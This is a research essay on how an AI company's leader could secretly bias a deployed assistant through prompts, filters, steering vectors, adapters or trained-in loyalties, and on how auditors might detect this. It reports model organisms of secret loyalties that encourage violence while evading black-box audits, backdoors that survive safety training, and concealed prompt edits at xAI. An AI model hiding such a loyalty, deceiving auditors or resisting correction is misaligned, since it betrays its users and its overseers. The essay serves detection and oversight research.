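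The essay that reproduced the passage explains that users who receive a deliberately weakened answer don't know there is anything to complain about, whereas complaints from people whose harmless requests triggered visible filters have helped Anthropic make its classifiers more accurate. The company could also widen the invisible limit later, and users couldn't tell the change from an ordinary decline in quality. Many safety researchers do work that resembles frontier development, and several told the essay's author that they couldn't work out whether the limit applied to them.

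Anthropic defended its choice but conceded that it had been wrong. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, the company said that people can probe visible safeguards, so these take time to make robust. It said it could aim invisible safeguards more narrowly, which allowed it to release the model quickly with very few false positives. The essay had suggested a similar technical reason. People who try to defeat a filter often adjust a prompt repeatedly and use each refusal as feedback, and a slightly worse answer gives them much less information. But the essay also raised the question of why, if invisible safeguards work so well, Anthropic did not use them against cyberattacks, where misuse seems more dangerous. Anthropic did not answer that in its statement.

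The company also gave a national-security reason. A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez (*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, 2026) that the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that the safeguards stop Claude from eroding that lead, for instance by optimising an adversary's chips. This is a reason to restrict the help, but it doesn't justify hiding the restriction from users.

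Anthropic announced the reversal on 10 June. Users would now be told when a flagged request went to Opus 4.8, and programmers who called the model directly would receive a reason for the refusal. The company warned Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers, which fits its claim that the invisible version had been more precise. In a comment under the essay, one user said they had been switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. The answer was good enough that they would not have noticed the switch if they hadn't been told.

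The restriction on frontier development remains, but users can now see it. According to Anthropic, a notice explains each switch and a label identifies the model that answered. Users can also turn off automatic switching, and then a flagged request pauses the conversation. The changelog in the revised system card records that the original safeguard was replaced. The section that had described that safeguard no longer gives its methods or the share of traffic it affected, though a later section mentions that it involved "runtime modification" of the model's capabilities.

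Anthropic had disclosed this policy, and it did not serve the company's leader. None of the critics claimed that it favoured the chief executive, Dario Amodei, or changed what the model wrote about him. It is relevant to Larkfield because Anthropic had given a public product a way to alter answers to selected requests, and users could not tell whether a particular answer had been affected. If Larkfield did something similar to benefit its chief executive and did not publish the policy, the director would have even less information.

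### Steering vectors and adapters

Prompt modification works as described in the previous section, but is applied automatically to selected requests. The other two methods Anthropic named change the model's computation but not its stored base weights.

A model processes text in layers, and each layer produces long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent what the model has read so far. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which the serving software adds to the activations at a chosen layer:

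h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original list, v is the steering vector and α is a number that sets its strength. Researchers often derive v from two sets of texts, such as cheerful and gloomy ones, by averaging the activations for each set and subtracting the gloomy average from the cheerful one. Adding v while the model writes tends to make its output more cheerful, and setting α to zero restores the original behaviour.

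Steering is imprecise because a direction that represents one quality may overlap with others. When Anthropic's researchers steered Mythos 5 away from awareness that it was being graded, this also affected how the model communicated during coding tasks. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the Fable 5 safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures, but that the launched version did not increase the signs of distress Anthropic was monitoring. A steering vector meant to make Larkfield's assistant warmer toward the company's chief executive might make it warmer toward executives in general, or worse at reading accounts.

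An adapter is a small set of additional weights, and training one is the commonest form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Much of a model's computation consists of multiplying activations by large tables of weights, called matrices. In the most widely used kind of adapter, developers keep a matrix W fixed and train two thin matrices, B and A, whose product changes its effect:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, together they hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 per cent as many. Developers can keep B and A in a separate file, which the serving software loads for some requests and not for others.

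An adapter can give the model a new learned preference, which routers, filters and retrieval settings cannot do. Larkfield could train one on answers that defend the chief executive, and the model would then write the defence itself. This requires examples and a training run, as a change to the main weights would. But the company can use the adapter like a setting, applying it to a few accounts and removing it without replacing the model.

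An adapter could belong on either side of the comparison. The checkpoint stays the same, so the adapter is part of the deployment layer, but its bias comes from training, as it would with a change to the weights. The digital fingerprint proposed by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar would not expose the adapter, because recomputing the fingerprint from Larkfield's main checkpoint would give the expected code even while the director was receiving answers from W′. A useful check would have to cover every adapter and steering vector the service can load, and the settings that determine when it loads them.

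An engineer can also add BA to W and save the result as a new checkpoint. The fingerprint would then change, and every service that used the checkpoint would have the preference in its weights.

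## What happens when the behaviour is trained into the weights?

Once Larkfield merges an adapter into its main weights and saves the result, it has no separate file or setting to switch off. The preference for the chief executive is stored in the same weights that let the assistant read accounts and write German. Such a bias takes more work to create than a hidden instruction, but it stays with the model wherever the weights are used. Researchers have built small models with such biases to test whether audits can find them.

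### One set of weights, different behaviour

During training, software shows the model an example, measures how much probability the model gave the desired answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that answer more likely. The adjustments do not produce a rule that an engineer could later read. But they can tie an answer to features of the text that the model's activations already represent, such as its subject, its tone and who seems to be asking. If the examples show one behaviour when a feature is present and ordinary behaviour when it is absent, the model learns both.

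The probability of each possible answer depends on the model's weights and the text it receives. Every user gets the same weights, so only the text can change these probabilities. Training might make the model more likely to answer "keep him" only when a user asks whether Larkfield should replace its chief executive. Someone who tested the assistant on recipes, contracts and code would then get the same answers as from an unbiased model.

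Every copy of the checkpoint has the bias, including one that a customer runs on its own servers without Larkfield's prompts, routers or filters. Models derived from the checkpoint may also inherit it. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites two studies in which behavioural traits passed from one model to another through training data, even after the data was filtered. To remove the bias, Larkfield would have to return to an earlier checkpoint or retrain the model.

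### A loyalty to one politician

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger built what they describe as the first model organisms of narrow secret loyalties. They used three sizes of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an openly downloadable model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. The models were meant to be loyal to a real politician, whom the paper does not name. If a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician, the models were meant to encourage the user, even toward violence or sabotage. In all other conversations, they were meant to behave like normal assistants.

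The test and training conversations came from different AI models, so the loyal models could not succeed by recognising a familiar style. Lamerton and Roger also trained a fourth model without any examples of when it should hold back.

| Model | Acted loyally in matching conversations | Same politician, wrong situation | Matching situation, another politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 70.0% | 2.0% | 1% |
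| 7 billion weights | 69.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| 32 billion weights | 70.0% | 2.5% | 0% |
| 7 billion, no examples of holding back | 77.0% | 22.0% | 19% |

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether each conversation showed the loyalty. It agreed with human labels in 45 of 50 cases. In the other five it flagged a harmless conversation, so the true rates are probably a little lower than the measured ones.

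On ordinary conversations the training changed almost nothing. The team measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible next word v:

KL = Σ P(v) ln( P(v) / Q(v) )

P is the original model and Q the trained one, and identical models score zero. A model that used to choose between two words at even odds and now chooses them 55 to 45 scores about 0.005. The three main models scored 0.002 to 0.004 on average. A user who tried one of them on everyday tasks would have had no reason to suspect it.

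### What an auditor has to know

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models using only their inputs and outputs, at five levels that each gave the auditor more information than the last. They used five fixed techniques: asking the model directly about its loyalty, writing the opening of its answer for it to continue, doing the same with its supposedly private notes, having it complete plain text outside the chat format, and having it write the user's messages as well as its own. Each technique produced 30 answers per model at each level.

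| Level | What the auditor knows | Highest detection rate for any technique on the three main models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | The situation that activates this loyalty | 0% |
| 4 | The principal, but not the situation | 17% |
| 5 | Both the principal and the situation | 33% |

The 17 per cent at level 4 is five answers out of 30, all from questioning the middle-sized model directly. Many of the other combinations of model and technique at that level found nothing. Zero out of 30 is still statistically compatible with a true detection rate of up to 11 per cent, though pooling all five techniques for one model lowers that limit to about 2 per cent.

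The team also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model. Up to level 4, Petri gave the loyal models and the untrained originals nearly the same scores. At level 5, people who read the transcripts found loyal behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of conversations with the three main models. But they also found loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of conversations with the smallest model before it had any loyalty training. A weak model may give extreme advice to anyone if the prompt pushes hard enough for it.

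Comparing the principal with other politicians was more informative. The auditors used the fixed techniques on the 7-billion-parameter model, both with the principal's name and with the names of four other politicians. The detection rate was 18 per cent for the principal and 4 to 8 per cent for the others.

The director at Larkfield would start with an advantage over most of these auditors, because the chief executive is an obvious candidate for principal and a conversation about his job is an obvious situation to test. That places her at level 5, which Lamerton and Roger consider unrealistic for an audit. Their figures suggest that she should recreate the situation instead of asking the assistant whom it serves, since the trained models acted loyally in about 70 per cent of matching conversations but seldom disclosed the loyalty. The behaviour would be harder to recognise than encouragement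 of sabotage, because a neutral adviser might also recommend keeping a chief executive after one bad year. She would have to give the assistant the same accounts under another executive's name and see whether the advice changed.

The experiment covers one politician and one kind of harmful advice, in models far smaller than those that companies now sell. The loyalty was also fragile, appearing less often in Petri's conversations than in the prepared ones, though the team thinks an attacker with more resources could make it more reliable. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note from January, estimated that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty at present. The May results are evidence against that estimate for narrow loyalties, but large companies run longer and more varied audits than those in the experiment.

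### Reading the training data

The training examples were easier to recognise than the trained models. Lamerton and Roger mixed the examples of the loyalty, which researchers call poisoned data, into growing amounts of ordinary conversation. They then drew 100 conversations at random from each mix and had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how concerning each was from 1 to 5, without telling it what to look for.

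| Poisoned share of the mix | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

The team concludes that monitoring works even when only a small fraction of the data is poisoned, because a single flagged example is enough to start an investigation. But the counts are very small, and they measure only the monitor's precision (the share of flagged conversations that were poisoned), not how many poisoned conversations it missed. A random sample of 100 from the first mix would contain 12 or 13 poisoned conversations on average, so with five top ratings, the monitor probably gave more than half of them a lower score.

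In each sample, two harmless conversations also received the top rating. At that rate, a data set of ten million conversations would yield 200,000 false alarms, and a reviewer would have to find the poisoned conversations among them. The share of poison in such a data set could also be much lower than 3 per cent. The three models trained on these diluted mixes still acted on the loyalty in 56 to 65 per cent of matching conversations. However, the team kept the number of poisoned examples roughly constant and added ordinary data around them, so the result does not show that fewer examples would be enough.

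The poisoned conversations were easy for the monitor to catch in one respect, because they encouraged violence. Larkfield's equivalent might be several thousand well-argued memos concluding that a chief executive deserves more time. A monitor that checked whether each memo was concerning would probably pass them all. A monitor that compared how often the data defended Larkfield's management and other companies' managements would have a better chance. Lamerton and Roger also warn that an attacker could craft data that appears innocent to any monitor. This is one reason Forethought wants companies to record everything that goes into training in a form nobody can alter, so that auditors can return to the data after they find something odd in the model.

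### Looking inside the model

An auditor with the weights can measure the model's activations as well as read its answers. In 2025, Marks and colleagues had teams of researchers investigate a model trained to pursue a hidden objective, without telling them what it was. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams identified the objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored the model's answers during training. One useful tool was the sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can try to label.

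An exercise with human teams is hard to repeat, because the teams know the answer afterwards. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 test models and had an AI agent investigate them. The models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B and cover 14 hidden behaviours. The team created each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it, and then used two methods to train the models not to admit it. One behaviour is a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The agent could question a model at length and then make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any guess was right.

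The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of its runs using ordinary chat alone. The best additional tool raised this to 58 per cent by having a second model write many varied openings for the test model to complete as plain text. Tools that read the model's activations helped with some models but did worse than chat alone on those given the stronger training against confessing. These averages cover all 14 behaviours, several of which, such as constant flattery, appear in everyday answers.

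The agent's success depended heavily on how the team had trained the behaviour into the model. Averaged across the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents, and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training against confession. Lamerton and Roger also trained on conversations, which may help explain why their black-box audits found so little while the AuditBench agent often succeeded. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports a similar problem for tools that read activations. Among test models that showed the same behaviour equally strongly, how well such a tool could interpret them varied widely with the training method. Success on a laboratory's test models is therefore a poor guide to success on a model that someone else trained by an unknown method.

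In the AuditBench behaviour closest to the Larkfield case, the model gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this bias through chat alone. When the agent could make the model write user messages itself, the model wrote messages from people who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and identified the bias in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. At Larkfield, the same technique might produce messages from invented directors asking about the chief executive, which would be a strong hint about what the training data contained.

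Two further methods compare the suspect model with another model. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on ordinary prompts. Since those prompts do not include the hidden trigger, the clean model never learns the hidden behaviour. The team then gives both models a wide range of new questions and scores each question x by the remaining difference, summed over the layers l:

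s(x) = Σ ‖ h_clean,l(x) − h_suspect,l(x) ‖

An auditor can start by investigating the highest-scoring questions, without having to guess the trigger or the behaviour beforehand. One of the test models favoured redistributing wealth, but only when a user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a position on policy. The team ranked 518 groups of questions and rated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the relevant ones filled the top ten places. The method scored about 0.32 for this model, against 0.02 for a random order. This was the weakest result among the four hidden behaviours the team had trained itself. A model that reacted to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter reached 0.74 on the better of two scoring methods.

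A political slant that depends on who is asking is also the most similar of the four to a bias that appears when a director asks about the chief executive. To find the bias about the chief executive, an inspector would need Larkfield's weights, a clean model for comparison and test questions that included some close to boardroom decisions. An earlier Larkfield checkpoint would be a poor clean model if the bias had been trained in before Larkfield saved that checkpoint.

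The other method does require a guess about the behaviour, though not about when it appears. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train the suspect model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour but allow only a small part of the trainable weights to change. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up more easily than one that does not. They express the result as a ratio:

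R = e(p) / e(1)

Here e(p) is how strongly the model shows the behaviour after training with a fraction p of the trainable weights, and e(1) is the same measure after training with all of them. Qwen3.6-35B, a public model, sometimes claims to have run code it has not run. When training could change only 5 per cent of the weights, R was 0.64 for this habit. It was 0.00 for lashing out in anger and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that a large search had not found in the model.

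The method also separated seven of the AuditBench models from a normal model, but the loyalty case was not among them. Kane and colleagues have not compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. An inspector at Larkfield could train one copy of the model on text expressing open devotion to the chief executive and another on text expressing the same devotion to a rival, then compare how quickly each copy changed. The inspector would need to interpret any difference carefully, because a model might know its own company's chief executive better for innocent reasons, such as press coverage in its pre-training data.

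### Spillover into other behaviour

Training meant to change one behaviour can change others, because all behaviours share the same weights. Betley and colleagues, cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, found that training a model on a narrow task could make it misbehave broadly. In their best-known example, models trained to write insecure code gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming.

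The fourth of Lamerton and Roger's models, which had seen no examples of holding back, showed a milder version of this. It acted loyally in 77 per cent of matching conversations, but it also encouraged extreme users in 39 per cent of conversations where they were angry at the politician. It seems to have learned to encourage extreme talk about him, whichever side the user was on. It also acted for other politicians in 19 per cent of the conversations about them, although the judge's errors suggest that the true figure is nearer 13 per cent. It did so mostly for politicians who resembled the principal, in 9 of 17 conversations for one politician and 0 of 11 for another.

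Spillover gives investigators evidence they can find without knowing the exact trigger. If Larkfield's training had spilled over, the assistant might defend chief executives in general, or at least those of technology companies, and a tester could notice this without ever thinking of Larkfield's own leader. Careful training can remove most of this evidence, as it did in the three main models, but it may survive in earlier checkpoints. Lamerton and Roger also trained a simple backdoor, in which a fixed phrase from the user made the model declare its love for the politician. Partway through training, the model did this for 21 per cent of inputs without the phrase, and by the end for 1 per cent.

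### Whether later training removes it

Companies keep training their models after the first release, so a preference trained into Larkfield's model in March would have to persist through any training the company did in April and May.

The best-known evidence that hidden behaviour can survive safety training is a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared, then applied the standard methods of safety training. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning from human feedback, further training on good examples and adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to provoke the bad behaviour, all failed to remove it. After the adversarial training, the models hid the behaviour better. The researchers had built these backdoors to test persistence, and the fixed triggers make them simpler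 than a loyalty. Lamerton and Roger point to later work in which simple probes of a model's activations could detect such backdoors.

More recent work adds evidence but does not settle whether loyalties survive further training. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* mentions a forthcoming study in which diluting poisoned data with clean data sometimes strengthened a backdoor. The AuditBench models kept their behaviours through a second round of training, but that round taught them not to confess and included fresh examples of the behaviours, so it was not an attempt to remove them. Lamerton and Roger did not test whether the loyalty they trained into their model would survive further training.

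Later training could also plausibly remove a loyalty, because training changes a behaviour when its examples involve that behaviour. If raters at Larkfield regularly scored the assistant's advice on company leadership and marked down one-sided answers, each round would tend to weaken the bias. A narrow bias might survive because no later example resembled its trigger, but a broad one would affect many ordinary answers, so later training would act on it much more often. To resist this reliably, a loyal model would have to recognise attempts to change it and behave well only while they lasted, which is far more demanding than following a conditional habit.

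Defenders might also be able to remove a loyalty they have not identified, if they are the last to train the model. Forethought lists this as an open question for loyalties activated by a secret password. One proposal is to train the model on clean data while restricting how far it can drift. Another is to teach it ten other passwords, train those out, and see whether the unknown one disappears too. Neither method helps if the company doesn't have to use the cleaned model. The note's author suspects that leading companies audit their trained models but do not reliably stop someone from replacing a widely deployed model with another. A leader could then leave the audited checkpoint alone and deploy a different one.

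### Planted loyalties and accidental ones

Researchers studying hidden goals in AI systems have mostly focused on goals that arise by accident in training. A planted loyalty should be easier to catch in several ways, but most of these advantages are weaker when the company's leader is behind it.

An auditor can start from a list of plausible principals, perhaps a few dozen names, whereas an accidental goal could be almost anything. But in Lamerton and Roger's tests, knowing the name raised detection to only 17 per cent at best. An auditor also has to find the situation in which the behaviour appears, so the work grows with the number of names times the number of situations. Running 20 test conversations for each combination of 25 names and 40 situations would take 20,000 conversations, not counting controls. Larkfield's director has only one name to check, which cuts the number to 800.

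Defenders can train a loyalty into their own model, using a method an attacker might use, and study the result. The attacker also has to check that his training worked, and a test that convinces him could convince an auditor. But he knows the trigger and the defenders do not, which is the difference between level 5 and level 1 in the table above. Defenders also have to pick the right method to copy, and the AuditBench results show how much the training method affects what an audit finds.

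Someone also has to order the training. If AI systems do most of the training work, the order may be a written message to one of them, and a company can search such messages much more easily than a model's weights. Searching them won't help much if the leader can use systems that keep no logs, or if he gives the order in person to a trusted engineer.

Different companies' models are unlikely to share a loyalty, because one person would have to gain access to all of them. The director could put her question to a rival's assistant and compare the advice. If the two agreed that the chief executive should stay, she would have more reason to trust the first answer. She would learn less from disagreement, because models differ for many harmless reasons, and the experiments on self-preference found that they tend to favour their own makers, so a rival's assistant might be unfairly harsh about Larkfield.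 The comparison would also stop being useful if one company's models became so much better than the rest that no other was worth asking.

Deliberate bias may be harder to catch in an audit than accidental bias, because a leader who knows how his company tests its models could have the bias adjusted until the model passed. Forethought suggests that companies may have to keep the details of their audits from some of their own staff. Because bias can also arise by accident, a leader could excuse a planted preference as a quirk of training, which is how xAI described Grok's searches for Musk's opinions.

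Unlike fixing an accidental flaw, catching a planted loyalty can end the threat from the person behind it. If an engineer had planted it, Larkfield could dismiss him, check his other work and train a new model. That would be harder if the chief executive had ordered it, because the employees who found it would report to him, and only the directors, whom the assistant had been advising, could remove him.

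## Which employees can see each kind of change?

Unless Larkfield's chief executive had an engineer's skills and access, he would need employees to edit a prompt, adjust a ranking or run the training. Those employees would know at least part of what they had done. The number of colleagues who could find out would depend on where they made the change.

A company can separately give employees the power to read a change, make it, approve it before it takes effect, and receive an alert when someone else makes it. At Larkfield, one engineer might be able to read the system prompt but not edit it, another might be able to edit it with a colleague's approval, and a third might learn of the edit only when a customer complains. The chief executive may have none of these powers, since he probably has no account on the system that stores the prompt, but he can tell employees who have accounts what to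 write.

### Who holds which power

Companies rarely publish who has access to what, so most of this table is inferred from the work each group does. "Documented" means that a company statement or press report describes people in that kind of job using the power in at least one company. The table also marks where executives can order a change.

| Group | System prompt | Routing and filters | Retrieval and ranking | Weights and adapters |
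|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product and prompt engineers | Read, make, approve (documented) | Read (inferred) | Read (inferred) | None (inferred) |
| Serving engineers | Read (inferred) | Read, make (inferred) | Read (inferred) | Read the list of files in use (inferred) |
| Safeguards staff | Alerted (documented) | Read, make (documented) | None (inferred) | Read test results (inferred) |
| Search staff | None (inferred) | None (inferred) | Read, make (documented at Twitter only) | None (inferred) |
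| Training researchers | Read (inferred) | None (inferred) | None (inferred) | Read data, make (inferred) |
| Auditors and interpretability researchers | Read, if given access (inferred) | None (inferred) | None (inferred) | Read activations (documented) |
| Security staff | Alerted to unusual access (inferred) | Alerted to unusual access (inferred) | Alerted to unusual access (inferred) | Alerted to unusual access (inferred) |
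| Support staff | Alerted by complaints (inferred) | Alerted by complaints (inferred) | Alerted by complaints (inferred) | Alerted by complaints (inferred) |
| Executives | Order, approve (inferred) | Order, approve (inferred) | Order (documented at Twitter only) | Order, approve (inferred) |
| Everyone else | Read, where published (documented) | Alerted, where the service shows notices (documented) | None (inferred) | None (inferred) |

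Outsiders learn much of what they know about prompts from failures. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, says that staff working on Claude Code added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words or fewer unless a task needed more. They tested it for several weeks, saw no loss of quality and released it on 16 April. Broader tests then showed a 3 per cent drop for two models, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

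The same account describes a fault that reviewers missed. Engineers meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a conversation after more than an hour, but the software kept clearing it at every later turn. The change passed several human and automated reviews, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. A sentence praising a chief executive would be far easier for reviewers to understand than a fault in how software stores text. But a ranking rule that happened to push his critics down the results might be no easier to understand, and a search engineer could approve it in good faith.

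Serving engineers, who run the software that loads the models and sends requests to them, are most likely to notice an extra adapter or an unfamiliar checkpoint. They would see its file name and the rule for when to load it, but not what the training had taught the model. Safeguards staff can tell more about a change to a filter because they write the rules, as described in Anthropic's account of its biology classifier. If Larkfield wanted a filter that caught criticism of its chief executive, it would have to involve these staff or give someone else their tools.

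Employees who handle the training data can see a change to the weights most directly. Auditors and interpretability researchers can examine the finished model, as Anthropic's researchers did when they steered Mythos 5 through its activations. But an auditor with full access to the weights may never see the prompt or search settings that customers get, and a product engineer who knows the prompt well cannot inspect the weights. Support staff might hear complaints about any of these changes without being able to look at the changes themselves.

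Only executives can order every kind of change in the table. The chief executive could ask each of several teams for a small piece of work that looked ordinary by itself. Employees trying to trace the change would then have to pool what those teams knew, and some of the teams might never have met.

Some people with access to the weights may work outside the company. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, OpenAI said in October 2023 that it did not distribute the weights of its unreleased models outside the company and its partner Microsoft. If OpenAI's leader had ordered a model trained to serve them, Microsoft's engineers could in principle have examined it, but having the weights would not have given them a reason to look for that loyalty.

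AI systems now also do some of the work listed in the table. In July 2026 Willison published a transcript in which members of Anthropic's Claude Code team said that an AI tool was landing 65 per cent of their product engineering changes. People still reviewed critical changes, but the team relied increasingly on automated review for the outer layers of the product. An automated reviewer can check every edit, which no employee has time to do. When Anthropic gave two of its models the faulty change described above and all the relevant code, the newer model found the fault and the older one did not. An automated reviewer would be a weaker check on a company's leader, who could have someone change its instructions.

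### Who spotted the changes at xAI

In February 2025, users of Grok found a line in its system prompt directing it to ignore all sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone at the company for confirmation, believing it would help (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). The company reverted the change once users pointed it out, and Babuschkin said that Musk was never involved.

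Babuschkin also said that code reviewers had missed the change, according to eWeek. That suggests xAI had a review step, but it failed to catch a plain sentence naming the company's chief executive. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, publicly asked whether people could change Grok's prompt without review, VentureBeat reported. It's unclear from Babuschkin's posts whether the reviewers overlooked the line or the employee could have made the change without their approval, and no outside investigation checked his account.

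Babuschkin offered the episode as evidence that xAI's openness was working, since users had been able to read the prompt. But The Decoder (2025) pointed out that the prompt told Grok not to display its instructions. Babuschkin said this was to prevent the model from including them in answers by accident.

The second change was much more noticeable. On 14 May 2025 Grok began adding claims about "white genocide" in South Africa to its replies on X, including replies to questions about business software. xAI said in a statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, that someone had modified the reply bot's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said that its code review process had been "circumvented", but did not say by whom or how. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’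 Glitches* (2025) reported the same statement.

xAI announced three remedies. It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, it would add checks to stop employees editing a prompt without review, and it would set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. Those answer separate weaknesses in the powers to read, approve and receive alerts. Until then, users had supplied the alert both times.

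Neither case shows that a leader ordered the change, and xAI denied this in the first case. But in both, one employee could get a politically loaded sentence into a widely used assistant, even though colleagues could read it. Those who could have read the line before it reached users either never looked or said nothing in public. Larkfield's line might be much less noticeable in use than unprompted remarks about South Africa, so catching it would depend more on whether a colleague happened to open the file.

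### When the order comes from the top

Employees who build a change for a leader necessarily see it. The clearest reported case comes from social media, where a ranking system selects the posts people see, much as a retrieval system selects the articles a model reads.

In February 2023 Musk, who then ran Twitter, was unhappy that his post about the Super Bowl had drawn about 9 million views while President Biden's had drawn 29 million. Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system* reports, based on documents and interviews with people familiar with the events, that his cousin James Musk asked Twitter's engineers for urgent help at 2:36 on Monday morning, in an internal chat message that notified everyone online. The company pulled about 80 people into the work. By that afternoon, engineers had deployed code that multiplied the ranking score of Musk's posts by 1,000 and exempted them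 from filters that limit how much one account can fill a feed. The engineers called the code a "power user multiplier", and it applied only to Musk.

Platformer published the story that Tuesday, less than two days after Musk addressed the team at a late-night meeting. Fortune (2023) reported that Musk called the article "bogus" and said he was going after a "disgruntled employee" he believed was its source.

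So many people were involved that the change was hard to keep secret, but this did not stop it. Platformer reports that Musk's deputies had told the engineers they would all lose their jobs if they did not fix the problem, and that Musk had dismissed a principal engineer the week before for telling him that public interest in him was falling. The engineers who could write and approve the code did as they were told. Some of them could still tell a journalist, though Musk's response showed that this was risky. Platformer also reports that the boost stayed in place after the uproar, at a lower factor.

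Uber's Greyball tool stayed secret for much longer. It showed a false version of the app to officials who were trying to catch Uber's drivers in places where the service faced restrictions. Current and former employees revealed it to the New York Times in March 2017, about three years after Uber began using it. Anyone who opened the Twitter feed that Monday could see that Musk's posts had taken it over, but Greyball affected only the accounts Uber had singled out. An employee or ordinary customer who opened the app would have seen nothing unusual, so exposure depended on people who knew about the tool from their work.

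An assistant that favours Larkfield's chief executive only when a director asks about his job would be closer to Greyball. But neither tool involved a language model, and both cases became public because employees talked. These two cases don't show how often comparable projects stay secret, because nobody can count the ones that did.

### Projects that most staff may not see

The security measures that protect an AI company from spies can also leave fewer employees able to notice when a leader changes the AI system. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, proposes five levels of protection for the techniques that make models better. Its central principle is the use of compartments, which are projects whose details are available only to people on an approved list.

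The compartments become stricter at each level. At level 2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. At level 3, a company gives projects codewords, has staff sign a non-disclosure agreement for each one, and uses its access system to enforce each project's list of approved staff. At level 4, encryption separates the compartments, so even an administrator with special privileges in one cannot read another's files. At level 5, nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. The levels describe what a company would need against increasingly skilled attackers, and they don't show what any AI company does now.

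Larkfield could cite security to limit work on an adapter for "executive communications" to a compartment of a dozen people, and the request would look like any other request for a compartment at the company. If the table's groups were split this way, the entry "read" would apply to a few named employees rather than whole teams. An employee outside the project who wondered what it was for would know she was not supposed to ask.

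Limiting access to the weights creates a similar tension. In its 2024 report on protecting weights, RAND found experts divided over how many people should have authorised access. Some said the weights could not be secure unless companies cut the number aggressively, for example to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. If a company cut access that far, its leader would have fewer people to persuade or replace. According to the report, restricted software interfaces can ease the trade-off by letting staff work with the weights without being able to copy them. An auditor could use such an interface to examine activations.

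Some measures in the two reports would help employees catch a leader who plants a loyalty. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include protected channels for whistleblowers at level 2, and since the levels are cumulative, the channels should remain when compartments are introduced. At level 4 they recommend an independent security assessment of each compartment. They also recommend mandatory holidays and rotation of duties, because irregularities can come to light when the usual operator is away. RAND's report on weights recommends that two or more people authorise sensitive operations and, at its own level 4, that the security team have the authority to refuse to compromise security for other stakeholders. Neither report discusses a chief executive who plants a loyalty, and the security team's authority would be useful against one only if he could not dismiss its head.

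### Could colleagues read a loyalty clause?

Banerjee, in *Secretly Loyal AIs*, considers a plain-text loyalty clause in the system prompt implausible. Anyone adding one would have to replace the prompt file that the deployed systems use, make sure only allies could see it, and prevent users from extracting it. They would also have to do this for every specialised prompt in the company and stop other employees from rewriting the text.

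Banerjee thinks a disguised clause, which colleagues could read without recognising what it meant, is more plausible. But someone would first have to train the model to understand it and then deploy that model, which would involve people from both the prompt and weights columns of the table. A strange string in a prompt also gives a reviewer reason to ask questions, even if she can't interpret it. Anthropic now tests prompts by removing lines one at a time and measuring the effect, and a company can delete a line that has no measurable effect and no owner who can explain it.

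One argument for worrying more about privileged text is that companies already train their models to prioritize the system prompt. Someone who changes the prompt can use this existing obedience, whereas someone who trains in a new loyalty has to make it work across contexts. Redirecting the existing obedience might therefore take less data than training in a new loyalty, and that data might not appear to concern loyalty.

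This argument also applies to the documents that guide training, such as a constitution or model spec. If a company uses the same document to write training examples, score answers and instruct the models that monitor the trained system, one edit could influence all three, and the monitoring would be least useful for catching errors in the document.

When the change is a sentence in plain text, Banerjee's argument is mostly about how hard it would be to hide, and the other argument is mostly about how little work it would take to have an effect. The xAI cases support both arguments. One employee could make the February change, and users exposed it because they could read it.

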